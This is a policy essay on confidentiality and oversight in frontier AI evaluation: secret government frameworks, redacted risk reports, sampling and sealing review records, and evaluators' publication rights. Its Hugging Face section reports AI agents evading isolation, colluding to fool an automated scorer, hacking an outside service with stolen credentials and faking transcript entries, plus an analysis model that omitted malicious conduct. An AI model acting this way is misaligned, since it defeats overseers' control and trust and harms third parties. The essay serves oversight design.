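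There is a good case for keeping the exact threshold and the hacking tests secret. A developer that knew the threshold could stop just below it, and an attacker could learn from the tests which abilities worry the government most. These reasons don't apply to much of what the order led people to expect from the framework, such as rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property. Knowing how long officials may keep a developer's files would help an attacker very little, but a developer would want to know it when deciding whether to hand over its secrets.

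On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to the president asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) organised the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but wanted the standards, requirements, structure and operational details made public. They argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

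Some evidence already supported that argument. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported in August that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. The campaign group Protect Democracy had sued for the records and received 132 pages, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, called a very partial disclosure.

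A binding scheme could not easily rely on secret thresholds. US law generally stops an agency from enforcing an unpublished general rule against someone who had no actual notice of it. The agency could notify the large developers privately, but a small developer that crossed a threshold it had not been told about would have a strong defence.

#### Reviews the public no longer sees

In June 2026, officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing unit, to pause its public reports while they implemented the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gizmodo. The report, based on unnamed sources, linked the instruction to fears that advanced models could assist cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons. The center was to continue testing models and working with other agencies.

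Officials reasonably worry that a government report that a model is good at hacking will attract criminals to it. But pausing whole reports also withholds the conclusions and overall scores that evaluators can usually publish safely. Decision-makers inside the government are unaffected, but customers, smaller agencies abroad and Congress lose a source they could compare with the developers' own claims.

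Political pressure also becomes harder to notice. In November the Associated Press reported that staff of the center, by then renamed, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News carried the story (*AP sources*, 2026) under a headline that mentions concerns about independence. If the center softened a finding after a call from that office, outsiders would have no earlier published report to compare it with.

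#### Anthropic and the British institute

One country's security clearances and classified arrangements don't extend to another unless their governments agree to share. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI safety institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The report gives no reason for the decision, but it describes fears in Britain that the US government would become the only one to review frontier models.

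On the same day, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an organisation that had examined security incidents at OpenAI, so it was not refusing all outside reviewers. Conner asks whether the unpublished US framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, that could explain a refusal like Anthropic's, but nobody can confirm this without seeing the text. A British regulator with binding power would not have to accept such a refusal for models sold in Britain, although a company facing conflicting orders from two governments might not release the model there.

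### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies say they promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

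Few evaluation results could do more damage if leaked than a method for breaking widely used encryption. A mathematical weakness in an encryption algorithm can't be patched, so users have to move to different algorithms, known as post-quantum cryptography because their designers meant them to resist quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish their move in the first half of 2027, and much of the world will take longer. Adversaries are also collecting encrypted messages now in the hope of reading them later, so a leaked method could expose past secrets as well as future ones.

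The public first heard about the discoveries from the government on 2 December, when the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new algorithms. In a separate statement that day, the NSA and two other agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several common encryption methods but did not say that any of them was broken.

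The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and that it affected algorithms in current use. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms.

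So officials in two countries could assess a dangerous finding and vouch for it without the method becoming public. This is the best recent example of what cleared reviewers make possible. The British confirmation may not have been independent, though, because Whitehouse did not say whether the agency's mathematicians had checked the work themselves or relied on the Americans.

It was also easier than most safety reviews. A mathematician can follow an attack and check whether it works, but a reviewer trying to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability has nothing as definite to examine. Anthropic and OpenAI also had less reason to mislead anyone, because they were reporting a problem and no release depended on the answer.

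#### What outsiders could work out

Experts without access soon began guessing from the official guidance. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected several reactions. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda concluded that the most common elliptic-curve methods were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, and that the older RSA method might do as a stopgap. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that Cloudflare had been briefed. He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected.

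If Valsorda is right, withholding the names of the algorithms delayed their identification only briefly, because the advice on what to replace revealed them. Withholding the method still provides substantial protection. A regulator that publishes an order to fix something will often reveal the weakness in the same way.

Others thought there was too little evidence to draw any conclusion. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*, Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, offered three possible explanations: a new attack that runs on ordinary computers, a more efficient attack for quantum computers, or better error correction for quantum computers. Postlethwaite saw no public evidence favouring any of them. The companies' statement two days later seems to rule out error correction, because it places the weaknesses in the mathematics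 of the cryptography. It leaves open whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

The public also could not check what an attack would cost, how long the companies had waited before telling the government, or whether the threat was distant. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the mixed messages left even security experts struggling to judge how serious the threat was, and the prices of Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged.

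Another Anthropic discovery, published two days before the NSA's warning, caused less lasting confusion. It concerned a possible quantum attack on the new post-quantum standards. Anthropic first showed its results to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel whose members include Dan Boneh of Stanford and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins (Wheatley, 2026, *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation*). It then published four papers. The panel calculated that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, which no computer could ever perform (Martin, 2026, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). Anyone who doubted the figure could read the paper. Anthropic could be this open because the attack was useless in practice.

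For a practical attack, a company could in principle prove its claim and still keep the method secret. Suppose that the weakness did affect elliptic curves. There, a public key Q comes from a private number k and a fixed point G on the curve:

Q = kG.

Computing Q from k is quick, and the system is secure only if nobody can compute k from Q. Outside cryptographers could choose a new Q without knowing k themselves, for example by deriving Q from the next day's newspaper. If the company then announced the right k, anyone with a laptop could check it in well under a second. The demonstration would convince sceptics, but hostile governments would also learn which system had been broken and that the problem was worth their mathematicians' time. The company would also need to be able to afford the attack, and no public information shows whether it could.

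## Deciding from summaries instead of raw material

A body that votes on the release of a frontier model could rely on other people's accounts, as the public had to when Britain's cyber security agency vouched for the new weaknesses in encryption. It would read a company's risk report or a summary prepared for it. The raw material (the original logs, transcripts, test results and internal documents) would stay with the few people who need it.

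How much summaries help depends on who votes. In the worked example, letting only two of ten ordinary reviewers read the raw material would cut the added yearly risk of a leak from 0.10 percentage points to 0.02, which is too small a reduction to justify a worse decision. But ten voters who are each 100 times as likely to leak as an insider would add 9.1 points, so keeping them away from the raw material is worth some loss in the quality of the decision.

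### Three ways to prepare the summary

| Design | Who reads the raw material | What the deciding body reads | What can stay hidden | How an omission would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company writes the summary | Company staff | The summary | Anything the company leaves out or has not noticed | A whistleblower, an outside victim or a later accident |
| A trusted team writes the summary | The team, as far as its access goes | The team's summary | Anything the company keeps from the team, and anything the team overlooks or plays down | A comparison with the company's own account, or a second team's reading of the same material |
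| The deciding body can demand records | Whoever writes the summary, plus the voters for records they ask for | The summary, an index and the records it demands | Records missing from the index | Checks of the records against the summary |

A company-written summary exposes the least information and costs the least to provide, but it can still be long. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* runs to 186 pages and bases its case about misaligned models on eight numbered claims. A careful reader can find weaknesses in such an argument without seeing the underlying records. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected that Anthropic's February report had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before automating it fully. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed another part of the August report using only Anthropic's internal version of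 it, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers with this level of access can find gaps in the reasoning but can't tell whether the company left out a test result.

A trusted team can examine the raw material and summarise it for the deciding body. Anthropic describes a similar arrangement with outside evaluators, who get deep access and then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with people who can't have that access. The deciding body still depends on the team's sense of what matters, and a team that has worked beside a company's staff for months may come to share the staff's view. One precaution is to have a second, smaller team summarise a tenth of the material without seeing the first summary. If the two summaries differ, the deciding body knows that the judgement was close. However, this means a few more people learn the secrets in that tenth.

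Giving voters on the deciding body the power to demand records improves the summary even if they seldom use it, because the summary's writer can't predict which records they will ask for. The company must give them an index of every record and a hash of each file before they make any demands. Voters can then read the records they demand in a supervised room. Their main difficulty is knowing what to ask for. They may also ask for so much that the summary no longer protects confidential material, so a statute might set a quota and let a referee raise it.

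No body that decides on frontier releases has this power today. Congress could come closest. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) backs a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, partly to obtain an unredacted METR report. But a congressional committee cannot stop a release by itself, and a company can contest a subpoena for months.

### The Hugging Face investigation

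On 8 July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Some of the tasks were impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents shared a message board that one of them had improvised inside a software store, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents used the board mainly to look for ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, looking for clues to how the scorer worked.

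The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They had agreed with the company on seven questions about the incident: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last one. The agreement left out the questions that a body deciding on OpenAI's next model would probably care most about: whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into OpenAI's own systems, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and whether the planned fixes would be enough.

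The investigators could not query the research model that ran about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could therefore read what the agents had done, but could not test how the model would act in a different situation.

The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems. They had to ask for data, and OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps in a draft report. In mid-August OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler rule that aimed to catch every agent that had used the main message board. They learned only on that last visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent that had organised much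 of the work. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the first set in bad faith. Still, if the investigators had stopped after two days, as planned, they would have published a less accurate account.

Wijk and colleagues are unusually open about what they could not establish:

- They could not rule out that agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By the 19th, agents had gained administrator rights on the machines that stored it. The investigators thought tampering unlikely.
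- At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the fakes they found were obvious small tests. A skilful fake would have been harder to find.
- They did not know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.
- They did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

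Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol read them, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The same model had run about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. They did catch it making mistakes. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave the change an innocent description. The AI-written account never spelled out that the agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. A deciding body that read only the final summary could not have noticed this omission, because it occurred two steps before the summary.

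The investigators also admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing choices, though they stand by their conclusions. A team working for a binding reviewer would have less reason to worry, since it wouldn't need an invitation.

A company's own account can contain what an outside team was not allowed to examine. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* disclosed that the company had missed several earlier signs of its models breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The outside investigators' agreed questions did not cover that failure. A decision-maker would have wanted both the company's report and the investigators' report, and the power to ask about gaps between them.

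### What METR saw in Anthropic's August report

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold: the company meets it if it observes or expects progress in its models' abilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

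METR read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

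So the public sentence was true, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how unsure Anthropic was about it. Those were the facts that mattered for a decision that depends on the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. A regulator could easily prevent this kind of omission by requiring any summary that puts a model below a threshold to include the estimate and its range.

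METR saw much more than the private report. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They had measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. They also learned when each model became available to most employees, which let them place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as released ones.

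Mowshowitz points out that a reader who saw only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That reading doesn't fit once the unreleased models are included. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a composite of many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking all its evidence together, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. That judgement describes October 2026, so it doesn't by itself show that Anthropic was wrong in August. The private report is better evidence of what the public report left out.

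METR's access had limits too. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. Because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence before publication, the public cannot check either of the two summaries it now has, which differ in emphasis. When the August report appeared, Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found it moderately encouraging on the presumption that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it", and readers of any company-written summary have to make a similar presumption.

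### Checking a sample of the records

A deciding body that can demand records need not make any such presumption, but it can't read everything. Suppose that a company summarises 2,000 incident records and a reviewer compares 100 of them, chosen at random, with what the summary says about them. If K of the 2,000 are misdescribed, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − C(2000 − K, 100) / C(2000, 100),

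where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

| Misdescribed records | Chance that 100 random checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 87% | About 140 |
| 4 | 19% | About 1,050 |
| 1 | 5% | 1,900 |

Random checks are good at exposing careless summaries but can easily miss a few deliberate misdescriptions. If a random sample of 100 records contains no errors, a reviewer can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 58 records in the full set are misdescribed. A company with something to hide may need to misdescribe only the three or four records that would keep it from getting approval.

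The percentages also hold only if the reviewer recognises every misdescribed record they read. If the reviewer recognises only half, the 87% falls to about 64%. This worry seems realistic after the Hugging Face case, where the investigators found many messages and passages of reasoning hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context.

Targeted checks work better than random ones when the reviewer has a good idea where the problems would be. Suppose the company's monitoring software flagged 150 of the 2,000 records as serious. Checking 100 of those 150 has a 99% chance of finding at least one of the four misdescribed records if all four were flagged, and no chance if none were. Targeting the flagged records is therefore better than random checking if the chance that they include all four is above roughly one in five. The reviewer could also target records that someone edited afterwards,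 or records from the weeks just before the company asked for approval.

A company that can guess what the reviewer will check will hide things elsewhere, so it makes sense to split the checks. If the reviewer makes 60 checks in the flagged group and 40 at random across the rest, the chance of finding at least one of the four items is 87% if all four are flagged and 8% if none are. The reviewer should choose what to check only after the company has committed to the summary and the index.

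Sampling from the index can't reveal records missing from it. To find those, the reviewer has to start from another trace of the same events and look for the matching records. Wijk and colleagues did this by drawing 100 messages at random from the agents' board and searching the transcripts they had for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Such a check is much better evidence of completeness than a company's assurance. Door records, bills for computing power and the logs of outside victims could serve the same purpose in other reviews.

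Sampling would not have helped with Anthropic's phrase about a factor of two either. A reviewer who checked it against the private report would have found 1.97, which is below two, and might have marked the sentence accurate.

### Counting withheld evidence against approval

A binding reviewer, unlike an advisory one, can treat evidence that the company withholds as a reason not to approve. The rule could work like this:

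1. Before it sees anything, the reviewer publishes the claims that the company must establish and the kinds of evidence that bear on each.
2. The company may withhold any item, provided that it says so and says what kind of item it is.
3. The reviewer assumes that the item is as unfavourable as the rest of the evidence allows.
4. If the claim still holds on that assumption, the secret was not needed. If it doesn't, the company can show the item, offer narrower evidence or go without approval.

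If Anthropic had withheld its estimate of AI's effect on research from such a reviewer, the reviewer would have assumed a figure above two and treated the threshold as crossed. The company could still have kept the number secret by accepting whatever stricter safeguards follow from crossing the threshold. A company that withholds information will therefore more often face stricter terms than be refused permission altogether.

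Work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in the early 1980s explained why a rule like this leads people to disclose evidence. If buyers assume the worst about whatever a seller won't show, the seller with the best evidence shows it. Silence then looks worse for the next-best seller, who shows theirs too, and so on down the line. But the argument holds only if sellers have the evidence and lose nothing by showing it, and both conditions are doubtful for frontier AI.

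#### When delay is costly

Critics can reply that this choice still amounts to compulsion. Suppose that a delay costs the company $10 million a day, that a leak of its training method would cost it $5 billion, and that showing the method to reviewers adds 0.10 percentage points to the risk of a leak. The expected loss from disclosure is then $5 million, which the company loses in 12 hours of delay, so it would hand over nearly anything within a day.

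The pressure described in the reply is real but not decisive. The company can start the review months before its planned release, so that arguments over a document don't delay the release. If the review covers only public release, the company can also keep using the model internally during the review. It can still choose which evidence to offer for a claim. Drug companies work under similar pressure, since they can't sell a new medicine without showing regulators the trial data.

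The pressure becomes abusive if the reviewer can ask for information irrelevant to the decision. The reviewer should have to name the claim each request relates to, and a referee should settle disputes within days. Brundage and colleagues allow for this by limiting the adverse inference to refusals without adequate justification.

The $5 million calculation also shows a fault that critics tend to overlook. The company weighs only its own losses, so if it is in a hurry it will too readily hand over hazardous transcripts, even though a leak would mainly hurt other people. The reviewer should therefore not ask for hazardous details or copies of the weights under this rule, and should not count their absence against the company if it offers a supervised test instead.

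#### When the company does not know

The rule has no effect on evidence the company doesn't have. OpenAI did not know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week afterwards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). If it had applied for an approval that week, it could have handed over every incident report it had and still left out the break-in. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous requests, in its August report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company had not noticed the gap earlier, so no earlier summary could have mentioned it.

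If the rule applied only to withheld evidence, it would reward companies for not testing, because a company that never runs a test has no bad result to withhold. Treating missing evidence the same way fixes this. The company then has to show that it would have noticed a problem, as well as report the problems it noticed.

Reviewers can estimate how many incidents a company's monitors miss by secretly staging some. If they stage 50 and the monitors catch 40, the detection rate is 80%. If the company reported 16 real incidents over the same period, the true number is probably nearer 16 / 0.8 = 20. This assumes that real incidents are as easy to notice as staged ones, which may not hold because reviewers can only stage failures that somebody has thought of. The agents at OpenAI, for example, communicated through a software store that nobody had designed for messages.

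Companies may also fail to declare an item. A company gains from this if the approval is worth more to it than the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery. With a 19% chance of discovery, the penalty has to exceed about five times the value of the approval, and with an 87% chance, about 1.15 times. Better checks therefore let a legislature deter concealment with penalties low enough that a court might impose them.

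People outside the company sometimes learn of an incident before the company does. Hugging Face reports that it cut the agents off on 13 July, during the week when OpenAI was still unaware of the breach. Yet Goyal and colleagues note that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A deciding body that relies on summaries should give victims a way to report to it directly and compare their reports with the company's index.

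## Limiting what reviewers keep and publish

A review produces notes, logs, scores, transcripts and several drafts of a report, any of which can leak years after the decision. Deleting them early reduces that risk, but a court may later need them to find out why the reviewer approved or blocked a model.

### Who stores each record, and for how long

In February METR (2026) published an outline of how it handles confidential information. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see that model's outputs. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews and learn to avoid small slips, such as a revealing meeting title on a room-booking screen. Even confirming that METR lacks access to a model is a slip, because a listener can work out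 by elimination which models it does have.

These measures limit who sees a record, but METR gives no deadline in the outline for deleting it. METR keeps transcripts on its own evaluation platform. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had probed its public-facing systems in May 2026 and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by accident. If they had succeeded, they could not have taken anything METR had already deleted.

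A binding review could use a schedule like this one:

| Record | Where it stays | When to delete it | Who confirms deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' notes | The developer's site, encrypted so that its staff cannot read them | When the time for appeals has run out | The regulator's records officer |
| Logs of what reviewers opened | The developer's machines, with the key in neutral hands | After about two years, since leaks can surface late | Whoever holds the key |
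| Overall scores | The regulator's machines | Never | Nobody |
| Ordinary model outputs | The machines that ran the test | When the model leaves service | The regulator's records officer |
| Hazardous model outputs | A supervised room | When the time for appeals has run out | Two cleared officials |
| Draft reports | The regulator's machines | On publication, except for the draft that the developer saw | The regulator's records officer |

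The draft that the developer saw is worth keeping because it shows what reviewers changed in response to the developer. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes to their October review after feedback from Anthropic, and told readers that none of their conclusions had changed. A court could check a statement like that only by comparing the draft with the published review.

How much early deletion helps depends on how quickly a secret loses its value. Suppose that reviews finish at a steady rate, that the reviewer keeps each file for T months, and that the value of a secret halves every h months. Compared with an archive from which nobody ever deletes anything, the value at risk is

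1 − 2^(−T/h).

If h is six months, keeping files for five years, the minimum in the FRONTIER Act, puts 99.9% of that value at risk. Deleting them after six months still leaves 50% at risk, because the newest files are worth the most. A laboratory method for making a pathogen more dangerous does not lose value this way. For such material, cutting retention from five years to six months reduces what a thief could find by 90%, so the strictest deletion rule should apply to hazardous outputs.

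Nobody can prove that every copy of a file is gone, but a reviewer can get fairly close by encrypting each review's files with a separate key and destroying the key in front of a witness. This makes all the backups unreadable at once, though any decrypted copies made earlier stay readable. METR holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means that an outside auditor examined the design of its security controls at one point in time. A Type II audit tests whether controls worked over a period of months, so it would be better evidence that a reviewer deletes what it promised to delete.

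An American agency would have less freedom than METR. Federal agencies may destroy records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved, so an official cannot promise a developer to delete a file by a certain date unless the schedule allows it. The agency can avoid most of this problem by reading files on the developer's machines and taking no copy. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that privately held research data were not agency records under the Freedom of Information Act, even though the agency had a right to obtain them. But the agency in that case had never looked at the raw data, and a court might rule differently if officials had studied the files for weeks.

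### Keeping evidence for a later dispute

Deletion can also protect a reviewer who did a bad job. In autumn 2001, staff at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded large quantities of documents about their client Enron as the US Securities and Exchange Commission began examining Enron's accounts. One of the firm's lawyers had reminded them of its retention policy, which required them to destroy papers not needed for the audit file. A jury convicted the firm of obstruction. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then the firm had collapsed. American auditors of public companies must now keep their working papers for seven years.

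An AI regulator that has destroyed the transcripts from a review cannot defend its decision against a challenge, and a court cannot tell an honest mistake from a careless one.

A sealed record preserves the evidence, but very few people can read it. It relies on hashes, the short fingerprints that also identify programs in an enclave. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing even one letter produces a clearly different hash: the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. With the best publicly known methods, finding two files with the same hash would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

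A regulator could seal a record as follows:

1. On the day of the decision, the reviewers list every file they relied on, and the developer checks the list.
2. A program adds a long random number to each file and computes the hash.
3. The program joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until one hash is left. The regulator prints that hash in its public decision.
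4. The developer keeps the encrypted files, and a court holds an encrypted second copy. The regulator and the court each hold half of the key.
5. If someone contests the decision, the court opens the disputed file, recomputes the hash and compares it with the published one.

Combining the hashes in pairs lets a court check one document without opening the others. For a record of 2,000 files, the court needs the disputed file, its random number and 11 other hashes. The random number stops people from guessing short entries. Without it, if a file contained only Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up its research, a rival could hash every figure from 1.00 to 3.00 and see which one matched.

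A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the file since the regulator published the hash, but not that the file was complete or accurate when it was hashed. The investigators at OpenAI could not rule out that agents had altered the message board before the company copied it, and a hash of the copy would not have revealed any alteration. Hashing logs every hour, while machines are still writing them, leaves much less time for tampering. Publishing two hashes made by unrelated methods would also be an easy precaution, since Anthropic and OpenAI have not named the algorithms in which they found weaknesses in December 2026.

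### The argument over what reviewers may publish

Courts can open a sealed record, but customers, legislators and other researchers depend on what the reviewer publishes. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies privately sought significant control over publication because they were worried about their trade secrets.

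The companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, according to the same people. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, adds that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that the account did not describe all of its work. It said that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators may tell readers when it has made large cuts.

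The sources are anonymous, but neither company disputed their main point, since both confirmed that they keep some control. Anthropic's exception for new firms would be awkward in a binding scheme, because a newly created regulator would also be new to Anthropic's models. The September promises were also narrower than they sounded, because a company can leave every key finding in place and still remove the evidence for it.

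By then, evaluators had published their own conditions. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and Brundage's institute AVERI, released a letter with dozens of signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter called for freedom to publish, protection from retaliation and the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as a company's internal assessors have, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). It also called for several evaluators with different specialities at each company and direct access to the board. Board access partly addresses the secrecy problem, because an evaluator can show directors evidence that it cannot publish.

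The Forum also has a more detailed standard, AEF-1, which SecureBio helped write and follows. Under it, the evaluator controls the methods, the analysis and the text. The evaluator also discloses who funded the work, takes no payment that depends on the result, and tells readers if its access was too limited. SecureBio takes from this standard its rule that a developer may ask for cuts to protect business secrets, but not to hide poor results. SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's, so that readers don't have to rely on the company's description of its findings. In its account of the standard, SecureBio doesn't say who decides when the evaluator and the developer disagree about whether a passage is confidential.

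Under the approach METR set out on 14 October, a company may have the right to redact, but METR keeps the right to tell readers whether the company used that right and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. The next day Anthropic announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments, and that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they evaluate. For outside readers, this was an improvement on the veto that had applied to Jurkovic and colleagues' review.

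### METR's November assessment of Anthropic

The new terms got their first serious test on 5 November 2026, when METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR staff had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse data. Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations.

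METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to redact and removed most of the key evidence behind them. METR gave readers a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop the acceleration.

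Readers can still examine the calculation behind METR's figure of 1.9 for the speed-up in Anthropic's composite test score, but it is inconclusive on its own. Other reasonable choices of method give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR's team, which was not unanimous, relied partly on evidence that readers cannot see. Its rough guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up also rests partly on such evidence. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

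Readers lost more from the cuts because the hidden evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very unsure what to make of it. If it had been one decisive measurement, an honest reviewer could have reported what it implied and readers would have lost little. But another competent team might have reached a different conclusion from this evidence, and outsiders cannot check whether it would.

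Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. This defence is stronger here than it would be for most safety reports, because METR was studying what makes AI research go faster, and its best evidence was probably close to what a rival would want to copy. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer cuts but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all.

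Limiting what reviewers keep and publish also makes it harder to improve later reviews. In September, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, pointed out that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies do not make standard claims that an evaluator could verify. A team's mistakes are more likely to go uncorrected when nobody else has seen the evidence. Other researchers who could see METR's evidence might find a flaw in its method or a better way to do the next assessment.

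Redaction weakens an advisory report more than it weakens a binding decision. METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything, so its influence depends on persuading people who have not seen the evidence. A regulator that has read the unredacted report can base an order on it, and the order takes effect even if the public sees only some of the reasons. Redaction still makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the regulator is competent or has come under political pressure.

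### Repairing a redacted report

Five remedies can make up for some of what a redaction hides. They differ in how many more people learn the secret.

| Remedy | What readers get | Who else sees the secret | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction log | The place, length and reason for each cut | Nobody | A precise entry may reveal the secret |
| Reviewer's statement | An expert's view of whether the cuts change the conclusion | Nobody | Readers must trust the reviewer |
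| Neutral arbiter | A report without unjustified cuts | The arbiter | Few qualified people are neutral |
| Delayed release | The evidence itself | Everyone, after the delay | It may arrive after the decision |
| Full version for a regulator | The knowledge that someone with power has read it | Officials | The public still cannot check |

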